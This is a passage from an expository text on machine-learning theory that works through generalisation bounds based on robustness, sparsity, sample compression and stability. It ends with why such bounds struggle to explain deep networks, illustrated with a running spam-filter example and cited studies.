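The proof is difficult because there may be many empty cells, and their total probability is unknown. But the shares of the occupied cells add up to 1, and so do the probabilities of all the cells. The total probability of the empty cells therefore equals the total share of the occupied cells minus their total probability, so it is enough to bound the difference between share and probability in each occupied cell. Dividing delta equally among the K cells introduces only a factor of ln K, whereas the older proof had to account for 2^K collections of cells.

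If the emails in the ten-feature example fall into only 10 of the 20 billion cells of side 0.1, the gap bound drops from 1,665 to 0.50. It becomes vacuous again once the emails occupy more than 35 cells. Kawaguchi and colleagues proved that T stays small if the cell probabilities fall fast enough. For example, if the kth most likely cell has probability at most exp(−k/2), then 10,000 emails occupy at most about 25 cells with probability 0.95, however large K is.

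Kawaguchi and colleagues also counted cells on real image collections. A grid over the pixels has far more cells than there are images, so T is tiny compared with K. To make K smaller, they projected the images at random onto three dimensions. In one such test, about 60,000 images occupied fewer than 30 of 100 cells. They describe the improvement as near-exponential, which is fair for the number of cells but not always for the bound. With K = 100 and n = 60,000, the sampling term is 0.049 in the old bound and 0.164 in the new one with T = 30. The new term is smaller only if the images occupy at most two of the 100 cells. Projection can also make epsilon large, because it puts very different images into the same cell.

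### The worst cell and the average cell

Epsilon is a maximum over all occupied cells, so a single cell can make the bound vacuous. Under the 0–1 loss, this happens if a filter classifies a training email correctly but would misclassify even one other possible email in the same cell, because epsilon is then 1.

Than, Phan and Vu (2024), in *Gentle Local Robustness implies Generalization*, proved that this happens even to the best possible classifier when the classes overlap, meaning that similar inputs can have different labels. It happens however the overlapping region is divided into a finite number of cells. They replaced the maximum with an average of each cell's epsilon, weighted by the cell's share of the training examples. If epsilon is 1 in cells that hold 1% of the training emails and 0 elsewhere, this term falls from 1 to 0.01.

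Two further versions require less and give tighter bounds. One replaces the largest change in loss within each cell with the average change. The other drops the training error and uses the average loss on new examples in each occupied cell. Than and colleagues tested all the bounds on 20 networks trained on ImageNet, a collection of 1.28 million labelled photographs, using 10,000 cells and delta = 0.01. The table gives three of the bounds.

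| Network | Test error | Kawaguchi and colleagues | Largest change per cell | Average change per cell | Average loss per cell |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 0.302 | 1.527 | 1.527 | 0.917 | 0.625 |
| ResNet152 V2 | 0.177 | 1.337 | 1.333 | 0.552 | 0.468 |
| Swin Transformer B V2 | 0.159 | 1.345 | 1.342 | 0.551 | 0.444 |

The first two bounds are vacuous for all 20 networks, while the last two are always non-vacuous. But the average change and the average loss depend on the unknown source of the images, so Than and colleagues estimated them from 50,000 held-out photographs. If those photographs were used as an ordinary test set, Hoeffding's inequality would bound the last network's true risk by about 0.166. The tightest bound also explains little about why the network does well on new images, because the average loss per cell, weighted by the cells' shares, is almost the true risk.

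*Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification* (2025) replaces the robustness term with a measure of how the data are spread over the cells, which can be bounded from the training set alone. With about sqrt(n) cells, the bound's margin shrinks like 1/n^(1/4), so halving it takes 16 times as much data.

### A condition equivalent to generalising

Xu and Mannor also proved that the gap vanishes in the limit if and only if the algorithm is *weakly robust*. This means that, for each n, there is a set of possible test samples of size n that satisfies two conditions. The probability that a fresh sample falls in the set approaches 1 as n grows, and the average loss on even the worst sample in the set exceeds the training error by an amount that shrinks to zero.

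The proof uses the fact that a large fresh sample almost always has an average loss close to the true risk. If that average is almost never much above the training error, the true risk can't be much above it either, and the same reasoning works in reverse.

Weak robustness involves no cells and no similar inputs, so the theorem is close to a restatement of what it means to generalise. It also differs from pseudo-robustness, although Jakubovitz, Giryes and Rodrigues (2018) treat the two as one in their survey *Generalization Error in Deep Learning*. The algorithm that uses one email to choose among a million coin-tossing filters is weakly robust, because the other 9,999 emails played no part in the choice and the gap is therefore small. But pseudo-robustness would need cells in which the chosen filter is always right or always wrong, and a few thousand cells fixed in advance can meet this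 condition for only a small fraction of a million unrelated filters.

### Adversarial robustness

In machine learning, "robustness" more often refers to resistance to deliberate attacks. For example, a spammer might change a few characters to get a message past a filter. *Does Order Matter* (More, Das and colleagues, 2026) defines the adversarial loss at an input as the highest loss at any point within distance rho of it. A predictor is adversarially robust if its adversarial loss on new inputs is low.

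Adversarial robustness requires a predictor to stay accurate under attack, while algorithmic robustness is used to bound the ordinary generalisation gap. The algorithm that always returns the same coin-tossing filter is algorithmically robust with two cells and an epsilon of 0, yet a spammer can reverse the filter's label by adding a comma. Conversely, if no small change to a training email can alter the filter's label, epsilon is 0 for sufficiently small cells, but the usefulness of the resulting bound depends on how many such cells there are.

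Low adversarial loss on the training set doesn't guarantee low adversarial loss on new inputs. More and colleagues cite earlier studies in which continued adversarial training lowered this loss on the training set but raised it on new inputs.

### The law of robustness

The *Lipschitz constant* of a predictor is the most that its output can change per unit of distance between inputs. A small constant limits how much an attacker can change the output by making a small change to the input. Sébastien Bubeck and Mark Sellke proved in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry* (2021) that if a predictor with p parameters fits n examples with d features to an error below the noise level in the labels, its Lipschitz constant is at least of order sqrt(nd/p), up to logarithmic factors. A predictor with few parameters therefore can't fit noisy data this closely and also have a small constant.

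For n = 10,000 and d = 100, a predictor with 10,000 parameters needs a Lipschitz constant of order 10, and the constant can be of order 1 only once the predictor has about a million parameters. Fitting the labels usually takes about n parameters, so fitting them smoothly takes about d times as many.

The proof resembles the one for a finite class. Suppose the inputs are spread evenly over a sphere of radius 1 in d dimensions. The value of a predictor with Lipschitz constant L is then typically within about L/sqrt(d) of its mean. For a predictor fixed in advance, the chance that it follows the label noise on n examples is at most about exp(−nd/L²), up to constants. A class with p parameters contains roughly exp(p) distinguishable predictors, so one of them can follow the noise only if p is at least of order nd/L².

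The law needs conditions on the weights and the inputs. Bubeck and Sellke found three-layer networks with unbounded weights that violate it. *A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights* (2026) proves that two-layer ReLU networks satisfy it up to a logarithmic factor, however large their weights are. Such a network needs about one unit per training example to be smooth. Peter (2026), in *A Law of Robustness for Log-Concave Covariates*, relaxed the condition on the inputs, so that smooth functions of the inputs can deviate from their means more often than the original proof allowed. *The Price of Robustness* (2026) extends the law to classifiers, which need about nd parameters to fit their training data without a steep score or low confidence.

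*A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (Wu, Huang and Zhang, 2022) assumes only that the inputs lie in a bounded region, and shows that the Lipschitz constant must be at least of order n^(1/d) for n examples with d features. For 10,000 examples, n^(1/d) is 100 with two features but only 1.1 with 100 features.

The law sets a minimum size for smooth predictors that fit noise, but it doesn't limit their true risk. For example, 10,000 random points on the sphere in 100 dimensions are almost certainly at least 0.9 apart. A predictor can return the stored label, +1 or −1, at each point, fade to 0 within a distance of 0.45, and return 0 everywhere else. This predictor can memorise any labels, including random ones, with a Lipschitz constant of only about 2.2. Xu and Mannor's bound still holds for it, because a grid fine enough to make epsilon small would have more than 10^100 cells, which makes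 the bound too large to rule out memorisation.

Bubeck and Sellke called the link between their law and adversarial loss on new inputs a "fantastic open problem". More and colleagues took a step towards solving it for squared loss. If a predictor has a training error of E and a Lipschitz constant of L, an attacker who can move inputs by rho can raise its training loss to at most (sqrt(E) + L × rho)². The predictor's loss on new inputs can't fall below the variance of the label noise. With a noise variance of 0.25, no training error, L = 1 and rho = 0.1, the adversarial loss is therefore at least 0.24 higher on new inputs than on the training inputs. At L = 5 the guaranteed gap is 0, because the limit on adversarial training loss rises to 0.25, the same as the noise variance. A smooth predictor that has fitted noise can therefore seem safe from attack on its training data and still do badly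 on new inputs.

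## Sparse models: few features and few examples

A filter that uses ten features is simple in the everyday sense, and its short description gives it a tighter Occam bound. Suppose a company records 10,000 features of each email, writes each weight with 8 bits, and flags an email when the weighted sum is positive. There are about 2.7 × 10^33 ways to choose ten features, so specifying the choice takes about 111 bits, and the ten weights take another 80. At n = 10,000 and delta = 0.05, the margin is 0.082. A filter that uses all 10,000 features needs 80,000 bits, and its bound is vacuous.

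| Features used | Description in bits | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21 | 0.030 |
| 10 | 191 | 0.082 |
| 100 | 1,603 | 0.24 |
| 1,000 | 12,684 | 0.66 |
| 10,000 | 80,000 | 1.67 |

The bound becomes vacuous when the filter uses about 2,600 features. The number of features available matters much less than the number used. If the company recorded a million features instead of 10,000, the margin for a ten-feature filter would rise only from 0.082 to 0.095. The company can also choose how many features to use after seeing the data if it divides delta equally among the 10,000 possible numbers, which raises the margin for ten features from 0.082 to 0.085.

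*Generalization Bounds for High-dimensional M-estimation under Sparsity Constraint* (2020) avoids rounding the weights to 8 bits by combining the count of feature sets with stability. For any fixed set of ten features, an algorithm with a curved objective is stable, so the 2002 theorem bounds its gap. Dividing delta among all the sets makes the bound hold for whichever set the company picks. For a support vector machine with kappa = 1 and lambda = 1, this raises the bound from 0.037 to 0.19.

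### The lasso

Finding the best ten features is a hard computation, because no known method avoids searching an enormous number of sets in the worst case. The *lasso*, which Robert Tibshirani introduced in 1996, replaces the search with a convex problem. It minimises

average squared error + lambda × (sum of the absolute values of the weights).

Ridge regression penalises the squares of the weights instead, and it rarely makes any weight exactly zero. Suppose the features are unrelated to one another, the square of each averages 1, and least squares would give some feature the weight c. Ridge regression gives it c/(1 + lambda). The lasso moves c towards zero by lambda/2, and sets it to zero if it is already that close. With lambda = 0.1, ridge regression shrinks a weight of 0.5 to 0.455 and a weight of 0.03 to 0.027, while the lasso shrinks them to 0.45 and 0. The ridge penalty on a small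 weight is almost nothing because the weight is squared. The lasso penalty grows by lambda per unit of weight from the start, and a weak feature never reduces the error fast enough to offset it.

A sparse predictor can also approximate one whose absolute weights have a small sum. Shalev-Shwartz and Srebro (2008) proved in *Low ℓ1-Norm and Guarantees on Sparsifiability* that if a predictor's absolute weights add up to B, some predictor that uses only about (B/e)² of its features has an expected loss at most e higher. They also showed that this number of features cannot be improved in general, except by constant factors. One way to find such a predictor is to draw k features at random, each with probability proportional to its absolute weight, and give every draw a weight of B/k with the original sign. If feature values lie between −1 and 1, the new prediction equals the old one on average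 and typically differs from it by at most B/sqrt(k). With B = 1, 100 draws typically keep the difference within 0.1, however many features the original predictor used.

### Protection against errors in the features

The lasso has a second interpretation that does not mention sparsity. Suppose the company's measurements of its features are slightly wrong. Write the values of feature j for all n training examples as a column of n numbers, and let an adversary add to that column any disturbance of length at most c_j. The company wants the weights that do best against the worst disturbance. Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2008), in *Robust Regression and Lasso*, proved that these are the weights that minimise

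length of the error column + sum of c_j × |w_j|.

If every c_j is the same, this is the lasso with the length of the error column instead of its squared length. The two have the same solutions once lambda is adjusted.

To prove this, let r be the column of errors that the weights w make on the undisturbed data. A disturbance d_j in feature j, of length at most c_j, changes the errors by w_j × d_j. The length of a sum is at most the sum of the lengths, so the new error column has length at most that of r plus the sum of c_j × |w_j|. The adversary can reach this limit by pointing every disturbance along r at full length, with the sign that makes the errors larger. The worst case therefore equals the penalised objective for every w, so the same w minimises both.

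This means a company that knows how accurately it measures its features could use that accuracy to set lambda. If the recorded values of a feature are typically off by 0.01, its column of 10,000 disturbances has length 1, so lambda would be 1. Dividing the whole objective by 100 then gives the root-mean-square error plus 0.01 times the sum of absolute weights.

Robustness also explains why the lasso gives some features zero weight. Xu and colleagues show that a feature gets no weight if some allowed disturbance would make it irrelevant. Suppose ten features determine the outcome and the other 9,990 are columns of random +1s and −1s. By chance, each irrelevant column overlaps a little with the ten relevant columns and the outcomes. The overlap typically has length about 3.3, and the largest among the 9,990 columns is about 6. If each column can be disturbed by a length of up to 7, which is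 an error of 0.07 per entry, the disturbances can erase all of these overlaps, and the lasso almost certainly drops all 9,990 features.

### The conflict with uniform stability

In the same paper, Xu and colleagues proved that the lasso is not uniformly stable. Two features that always agree in the training data are enough to make it unstable.

Suppose a company predicts a newsletter's open rate from whether it offers a discount and whether it goes out on a Friday. In 10,000 past newsletters, the company offered a discount in every Friday newsletter and in no others. Half of the newsletters had both features and an open rate of 0.8, and the other half had neither and an open rate of 0. With lambda = 0.1, any two nonnegative weights that sum to 0.7 minimise the lasso objective. A sparse solution puts all the weight on one feature, such as Friday.

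If we add one newsletter that went out on a Friday without a discount and that nobody opened, the discount feature explains all 10,001 newsletters better, so the lasso moves the whole 0.7 to it. The squared loss on another such newsletter drops from 0.49 to 0. If the lasso had originally chosen the discount feature, an unopened discount sent on a Thursday would have had the same effect. Sharing the weight equally does not solve the problem, because the extra newsletter would still move all of it to the discount feature, and the loss would drop from 0.12 to 0.

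Ridge regression with lambda = 0.1 gives each feature a weight of 0.364, because splitting the weight equally minimises the sum of squares. The extra newsletter lowers the Friday weight by about 0.0002 and the loss by about 0.00015. With a million newsletters, the change in the ridge weight would be a hundred times smaller, while the lasso weight would still change by 0.49.

Xu (2009), in *Robust Decision Making and Its Applications in Machine Learning*, extended the result to any algorithm that *identifies redundant features*, meaning that if two features are identical on all the training examples, at least one of the algorithm's best solutions gives weight to no more than one of them. The lasso satisfies this condition because moving all the weight to one copy leaves the predictions and the penalty unchanged. A penalty on the number of features also satisfies it.

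The theorem assumes that the algorithm ranks predictors in a sensible way:

- The order of the features does not matter, and neither does adding a feature that is always zero.
- Changing the values of a feature that two predictors both ignore does not change which of them the algorithm prefers.
- Adding an example that a predictor gets exactly right cannot lower that predictor's rank.

The proof gives the algorithm a second copy of every feature. Let w be the weights that the algorithm returns for any training set with the original features. With the doubled features, putting w on the first copy and zeros on the second is a best solution, and so is the reverse. Now consider a new example in which the first copy of the features is all zeros, the second copy is any input z, and the correct outcome is 0. The solution with w on the first copy predicts this outcome exactly, so it is still a best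 solution when the example is added to the training set. Without the example, the algorithm may return the solution with w on the second copy, whose error on the example is the size of w's prediction for z. Beta is therefore at least as large as the largest such error, which does not depend on n.

The published version of *Sparse Algorithms Are Not Stable* (Xu, Caramanis and Mannor, 2012) concludes that a sparse algorithm cannot be stable and vice versa. This is stronger than the theorem, which concerns only how an algorithm treats duplicate features. For example, ridge regression on ten features fixed before the data are seen uses few features and is uniformly stable. The theorem does not apply to it because this method does not treat all features alike.

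### Why the lasso can still generalise

Uniform stability is sufficient but not necessary for a small generalisation gap, as the majority vote between two filters showed. In the newsletter example, the lasso's loss jumps only on newsletters where the two features disagree, and none of the first 10,000 newsletters was of this kind. If such newsletters made up at least 0.03% of the source, a sample of 10,000 would miss them all with probability at most 5%. They are therefore probably so rare that switching features changes the true risk by less than 0.0003, but uniform stability gives them the same weight as common newsletters.

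Other bounds cover the lasso. If the company rounds its weights, the bound from counting sparse predictors applies regardless of how the lasso found those weights. *Supervised Metric Learning with Generalization Guarantees* (2013) points out that algorithmic robustness also covers sparse methods.

The instability matters in practice when people compare models. In cross-validation, an analyst repeatedly trains on part of the data and tests on the rest, then uses the results to compute a confidence interval for the error. The usual justification for that interval requires the algorithm's instability to be small relative to the variance of its loss. *The Relative Instability of Model Comparison with Cross-validation* (2025) examines this condition for the lasso and for soft thresholding, which moves each least-squares weight towards zero by a fixed amount. A single soft-thresholding model satisfies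 the condition, but the difference between two such models does not if at least one true weight is zero. The two models' losses are nearly the same, so the variance of their difference is tiny and the instability is no longer small relative to it. In simulations with ridge regression, the difference did satisfy the condition, because its instability shrank like 1/n⁴ while its variance shrank like 1/n².

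### The elastic net

The *elastic net* adds both penalties:

average loss + lambda_1 × (sum of absolute weights) + lambda_2 × (sum of squared weights).

The squared term makes the objective strongly convex, which is the condition that Wibisono and colleagues used. The absolute-value term is the same in the objectives with and without one example, so it cancels in the stability proof. The bound on beta is therefore the same as for the squared-norm penalty alone, with lambda_2 in place of lambda.

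The absolute-value term still sets the weights of weak features to exactly zero, so the elastic net is sparse in the ordinary sense as well as uniformly stable. In exchange, it no longer chooses between duplicate features. With both lambdas at 0.1, it gives the discount and Friday features a weight of 0.318 each. If a thousand features were copies of one another, it would keep all of them or none. Xu and colleagues found that the robust interpretation leads to a problem resembling the elastic net when the adversary can disturb the columns of features and the rows of examples independently.

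### Returning more than one model

Analysts often want a sparse model to learn which features matter, and a list that includes both copies of a duplicated feature is not much help. One alternative is to allow more than one answer. Adrian, Soloff and Willett (2024), in *Stabilizing black-box model selection with the inflated argmax*, run the lasso, or any other selection method, on many random subsets of the data and record how often it selects each model. They return every model that some small change in these shares would put ahead by a clear margin.

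The method is stable if there is a low probability that removing a randomly chosen training example produces a collection of models with none in common with the original. A theorem limits this probability for every training set, without assumptions about where the data came from. For example, a company with 10,000 newsletters could train on 100,000 random halves of its data and set the limit at 0.05. If only two models win, the method returns both when their shares of the wins differ by less than 0.11, and otherwise only the leader.

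In the newsletter example, about half of the random subsets include the one Friday newsletter without a discount, and on those the lasso selects the discount feature. On the others, the two features tie. If the lasso breaks the tie in favour of Friday, it selects each feature about half the time, and the method returns both. If the company removes that newsletter, the method returns only Friday, which was already in the collection.

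*Stability selection*, an older method by Nicolai Meinshausen and Peter Bühlmann, also trains on random subsets but keeps only features that appear in more than a set fraction of the selected models. With a 60% threshold, it drops both the discount and Friday features, although predicting anything requires one of them. *Quantifying uncertainty and stability among highly correlated predictors* (2025) proposes telling the analyst which features can replace each other. If features 1 and 2 are near copies, and so are 3 and 4, its method would report four models, each with one feature from each pair, and list the substitutes.

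Overlap between collections is a much weaker property than uniform stability, so the 2002 theorem does not apply to these methods. Averaging the predictions from the random subsets does improve uniform stability. Xu's 2009 thesis notes that if an algorithm trained on k examples has stability beta_k, the average over random subsets of size k has stability at most (k/n) × beta_k. But the average uses every feature selected on any of the subsets, so it is usually no longer sparse.

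### Keeping few examples

Some predictors are sparse in a different sense, because they depend on only a few training examples. Nick Littlestone and Manfred Warmuth developed this idea in an unpublished 1986 manuscript. In a *sample compression scheme* of size k, one function picks at most k training examples, and another builds a predictor from those alone.

For example, suppose a filter keeps 50 of its 10,000 training emails, labels any new email like the most similar of the 50, and makes no errors on the other 9,950. If somebody had named the 50 positions in the training set beforehand, the other emails would be a test set that the filter had never used, and the earlier calculation for predictors without errors would apply to it. Nobody named the positions beforehand, but there are only about 3 × 10^135 ways to choose 50 emails from 10,000, so dividing delta among them gives

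R ≤ (ln(number of ways to choose k of n) + ln(1/delta))/(n − k),

which is 0.032.

Naming 50 of 10,000 training emails takes 450 bits, so a predictor rebuilt from those 50 emails has almost the same bound as the Occam bound for a predictor with a 450-bit codeword, if neither makes training errors. The 50 emails may take millions of bits to write down, but those bits do not enter the bound because the emails are already in the training set. The 50 emails cannot also serve as test examples. A memoriser keeps all 10,000, which leaves no emails to test it on, so it has no bound.

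If the filter makes errors on the other 9,950 emails, Hoeffding's inequality replaces the calculation for error-free filters, and the true risk is at most 0.126 above the error on those emails. The scheme may also encode extra information in the order in which it stores the examples. Allowing this raises the bound for an error-free filter from 0.032 to 0.047.

### Support vectors

When a weighted sum can separate the spam from the legitimate mail, a support vector machine with a vanishing penalty finds the boundary that is as far as possible from the nearest training emails. This boundary depends only on emails at that smallest distance, called the *support vectors*, so the machine would return the same boundary if the company deleted the rest.

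In the earlier example with links and capital letters, the perfect filter had weights (1, 2). It can be rebuilt from just two emails, an ordinary spam message at (1, 0) and an awkward legitimate one at (0.6, −0.8). The boundary halfway between them also sorts all the other mail correctly. *Proper Learning, Helly Number, and an Optimal SVM Bound* (Bousquet, Hanneke and colleagues, 2020) uses a result of Vapnik and Chervonenkis that p + 1 examples are always enough for p features. With two features, that means three examples, and the compression bound at n = 10,000 is 0.0029.

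Vapnik and Chervonenkis used a short argument to bound the average error of this machine. Suppose we draw n + 1 emails, choose one at random, and train on the others. If the chosen email is not among the k that determine the boundary for all n + 1, leaving it out doesn't change the boundary, so the machine labels it correctly. The chance of choosing one of those k is k/(n + 1), so the average true risk is at most k/(n + 1), which is 0.0003 for k = 3. In 1974 they asked whether a bound of the same order holds with high probability, without the additional logarithm of n that comes from counting subsets. The question stayed open until 2020.

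### Stable compression

The answer depends on a property of support vectors that other compression schemes can lack. A scheme is *stable* if removing any example that it did not keep leaves the final predictor unchanged. Bousquet and colleagues proved that if a stable scheme of size k makes no training errors, then with probability at least 1 − delta

R ≤ (2/(n − 2k)) × (k ln 4 + ln(1/delta)).

With 50 emails kept out of 10,000, this bound is 0.015, about half the general bound. With a million emails, it is 0.00014, compared with 0.00055 for the general bound. For the support vector machine with two features and 10,000 emails, it is 0.0014, compared with 0.054 for the best stability bound for that filter.

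The proof replaces the huge number of subsets with a much smaller number of halves of the data. It cuts the 10,000 emails into 100 blocks of 100 and considers every way of choosing 50 blocks, which gives about 10^29 halves. The 50 emails that the scheme keeps lie in at most 50 blocks, so at least one half contains them all. By stability, training on this half alone returns the same filter, because it removes only emails that the scheme did not keep. The other 5,000 emails are then a test set, which the filter classifies without error. Dividing delta among 10^29 halves loosens the bound far less than dividing it among 10^135 subsets, and for a given k the number of halves does not grow with n. The factor of 2 appears because the test set is half as large. When the scheme keeps more than about 1,100 of 10,000 emails, the loss from the smaller test set outweighs the gain from counting fewer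 sets, and the general bound is better.

Without stability, the logarithm is sometimes unavoidable. Suppose each email selects one filter from a vast list of filters that label mail by coin toss, and a scheme keeps the email whose filter makes the fewest errors on the other emails. This is a compression scheme of size 1. With 10,000 emails, it chooses among 10,000 useless filters, and the chosen filter typically has a training error of about 0.481 and a true risk of 0.5. The gap of 0.019 arises because the scheme picks the best of many filters, whose number grows with n. The general bound of 0.025 is close to this gap. The scheme is not stable, because removing an email that it did not keep can change which filter makes the fewest errors.

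Removing any of the 9,950 emails that were not kept has no effect on the filter, but removing one of the 50 kept emails may change it completely, so beta can be 1. Stability here therefore differs from uniform stability.

### Wide margins and noisy labels

A compression scheme of size p + 1 gives no useful bound when there are more features than emails. Hanneke and Kontorovich (2020), in *Stable Sample Compression Schemes*, proved a bound that depends on the emails' distance from the boundary instead of the number of features. If every email's feature vector has length at most r and lies at least a distance g from the boundary, the true risk of the support vector machine is at most of order (r²/g² + ln(1/delta))/n, with no logarithm of n.

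The same bound holds for the Perceptron, Frank Rosenblatt's method from 1958. The Perceptron goes through the training emails repeatedly and changes its weights only when it mislabels one. Albert Novikoff proved that it makes at most (r² + 1)/g² mistakes, however many features there are. With r = 1 and g = 0.2, the limit is 50. An email that never caused a mistake never affected the weights, so the company could delete it and get the same filter. The emails that did cause mistakes form a stable compression scheme.

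The company learns the number of mistakes only after training, so it has to divide delta among the possible sizes. Hanneke and Kontorovich give size k the share delta/((k + 1)(k + 2)), and these shares add up to delta. For 50 kept emails and no errors, dividing delta this way raises the bound only from 0.015 to 0.016.

Noisy labels make the compression scheme larger. A soft-margin support vector machine keeps as support vectors every training email it mislabels and those it labels correctly but with too little confidence. If it mislabels 3% of 10,000 training emails, it has at least 300 support vectors, and the general compression bound is at least 0.14. Xu's thesis cites experiments on five data sets in which ordinary support vector machines needed many more support vectors than machines with a lasso-type penalty on the examples to reach a similar test error.

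Hanneke and Kontorovich extended the stable bound to schemes that make training errors, and again removed the logarithm, but with larger constants. With 50 kept emails, their margin is 0.17 at n = 10,000, compared with 0.126 from the general argument, and it becomes smaller only at about 2.4 million emails. A version that shrinks when the training error is small has even larger constants, and gives 0.36 for a training error of 3%.

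They applied this version to a nearest-neighbour rule that stores only part of its data. The rule goes through the emails in order and keeps each one that is farther than a chosen distance from every email already kept. It then gives the region around each kept email the majority label of the training emails in that region. The regions resemble the cells of a robustness bound, except that they depend on the training set. The gap depends on the number of kept emails, so it stays small when the mail falls into a few tight clusters, even if each email has thousands of features.

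## What the bounds say about neural networks

A neural network that classifies photographs usually uses every pixel, so the sparsity bounds do not suit it. It often has far more weights than there are training photographs, which makes a bound based on the number of weights vacuous. Such networks still predict well on new photographs, so any explanation has to come from some other property.

### Networks can fit random labels

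Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, trained the same networks with the same settings on two versions of CIFAR-10, a collection with 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes, such as cats and ships. One version had the real labels, and in the other they gave every photograph a class drawn at random. The table gives the results without regularisation.

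| Network | Weights | Test error, true labels | Training error, random labels | Test error, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception | 1,649,402 | 14.3% | 0% | 90.2% |
| AlexNet | 1,387,786 | 23.9% | 0.2% | 90.1% |
| Three hidden layers | 1,735,178 | 47.6% | 0% | 89.5% |
| One hidden layer | 1,209,866 | 49.5% | 0.7% | 89.4% |

With the true labels, all four networks made no training errors. With random labels, they still fitted almost every training photograph, but did no better than guessing on new ones. Random labels lengthened training by only a small constant factor. On ImageNet, an Inception network fitted 95.2% of about a million random labels from 1,000 classes.

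Zhang and colleagues showed that even a fairly small network, a two-layer ReLU network with 2n + d weights, can fit any labels on n different inputs with d features. The first d weights map each input to a different number. We then sort the inputs by this number and give each one its own unit, which outputs zero up to a threshold just below that input's number and rises after it. This takes n thresholds and n output weights. We set the output weights in order, choosing each one to make its own input's label right without changing the outputs for earlier inputs. For CIFAR-10 the network needs just over 100,000 weights, less than a tenth as many as the smallest network in the table.

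### Bounds that ignore the labels

Inception's generalisation gap was about 0.14 with true labels and 0.90 with random ones. A bound that has the same value in both cases must be at least 0.90, the error rate of random guessing, so it cannot explain why the gap with true labels was only 0.14.

VC bounds have this problem because the class of networks is the same whatever the labels are. Counting only the networks that training can reach does not help. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) point out in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* that training on random labels reached networks that fit those labels, so even this smaller class is not simple.

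Uniform stability has the same problem, because its definition covers every training set, including those with random labels. The expected gap is at most gamma, so a gap of 0.90 on random labels means that gamma is at least about 0.90, and gamma is the same for true labels. Training for fewer steps does not avoid this, since networks do not need many more steps to fit random labels than true ones. Zhang and colleagues conclude that progress requires a weaker notion of stability that depends on the data.

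Regularisation made little difference. When Zhang and colleagues trained Inception with randomly cropped photographs and a squared-norm penalty, its test error fell only from 14.3% to 11.0%. With the penalty alone, Inception and the fully connected networks still fitted random labels, and only AlexNet did not. These penalties were far too weak for the stability bound to be useful.

### Uniform convergence for the trained networks only

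Later bounds replaced the number of weights with quantities measured on the trained network, such as the norms of its layers or the distance its weights moved during training. Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, tested two of these bounds on five-layer networks trained on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. As the number of training examples n grew, the test error fell like 1/n^0.43, but the weights moved farther and the bounds grew like n^0.68. Ten times as much data divided the error by about 2.7 and multiplied the bounds by about 4.8. These networks were trained on one example per step, and the bounds behaved better with larger batches.

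Nagarajan and Kolter proved that uniform convergence can fail even for the smallest possible class, which contains only the predictors that the algorithm actually returns. In their example, put in terms of spam, each email has a few signal features that always reveal its label and a huge number of noise features. The algorithm adds the feature vectors of the spam emails in the training set, subtracts those of the legitimate emails, and uses the result as its weights.

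With 10,000 emails and ten million noise features, the signal moves a new email's score 4 units to the correct side. The noise moves it about 1 unit in a random direction, because the noise in one email is nearly unrelated to the noise in the others. The filter misclassifies fewer than one new email in 10,000. The weights also contain a copy of each training email's noise, which moves that email's score another 32 units to the correct side.

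Suppose we reverse the sign of every noise feature in the training set and keep the labels. The match in the noise now counts against each email and puts its score about 28 units on the wrong side, so the filter mislabels all 10,000. This mirrored set was exactly as likely as the original. Uniform convergence lets the company ignore a fraction delta of training sets, but the company must ignore the same ones for every filter. If delta is at most 1/4, some training set and its mirror image both remain. The filter trained on the first has a true risk close to 0 but an error of 1 on the second, so the bound is close to 1.

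Nagarajan and Kolter found the same behaviour in a two-layer ReLU network with 100,000 hidden units, trained to separate points on two spheres with radii 1 and 1.1. When they moved each training point to the other sphere and switched its label, the network mislabelled the whole new set. They conjecture that ordinary networks learn a boundary that is simple on a large scale but has tiny irregularities around the training examples.

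The mirrored set makes an excellent filter look bad, but the company worries about the opposite error, mistaking a bad filter for a good one. The theorem would not apply to a bound on the company's worry alone, but Nagarajan and Kolter knew of no technique that gives one. The theorem also does not cover training with explicit regularisation. Leave-one-out stability works well in the spam example, because removing an email from training lowers its score from 36 to about 4, which is still on the correct side.

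### Comparing measures of complexity

A measure that is useless as a bound might still show which of two networks has the smaller generalisation gap. In *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them* (2019), Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues trained more than 10,000 convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 and on photographs of house numbers. They varied seven settings, including depth, width, batch size and weight penalty, and trained every network to the same training loss. They then scored 40 measures on how well each ranked the networks by gap, from −1 for a reversed ranking to 1 for a perfect one.

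Such rankings can mislead, because a measure that reflected only a network's depth would score 0.362 even though it could not tell apart two networks of the same depth. Jiang and colleagues therefore also compared networks that differed in a single setting, and the depth measure scored only 0.11 on that test.

Many measures based on norms did badly, and the product of the layers' norms tended strongly to rank the networks in the wrong order. The best measures were based on *sharpness*, which is how much the training loss rises when the weights change slightly. Measures of training speed also had some success.

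The successes were not reliable. *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (2020) examined 24 of these measures and found that each one always predicted the wrong direction of change in at least one experimental setting. *Position* (2025) also argues that many of the measures are fragile.

### Limits on any bound

In *Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found* (2023), Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues asked whether a better formula could exist. They considered any estimate of the true risk that uses only the returned predictor, the training set and the hypothesis class. If the class has VC dimension d and there are at most d/2 training examples, every such estimate is off by at least about 1/8 for at least 49% of the combinations of algorithm and data source they studied.

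The same predictor and training set can come from very different sources. Suppose the data source draws evenly from 20,000 possible emails and the class can label them in every possible way. A sample of 10,000 misses about 61% of them. If the filter matches the true labels everywhere, its true risk is 0. If the labels of the unseen emails are coin tosses, its true risk is about 0.30. The filter and the sample are the same in both cases, so any risk estimate based only on them is off by at least 0.15 in one case.

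An estimate can also use knowledge of the algorithm. This works well for an algorithm that ignores its data, but Gastpar and colleagues proved that it fails for algorithms that learn certain rich classes well. One such class is the parity rules, which check whether an odd number of some chosen features is present. Two different parity rules disagree on half of all inputs, so the rule an algorithm picks has a true risk of 0 if it is correct and 1/2 otherwise. An estimate that is the same in both cases is off by at least 1/4 in one of them.

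These theorems concern bounds that are tight for every source of data. A bound can still be tight for a particular algorithm on a particular kind of data, and Gastpar and colleagues recommend looking for such bounds.

### PAC-Bayes bounds

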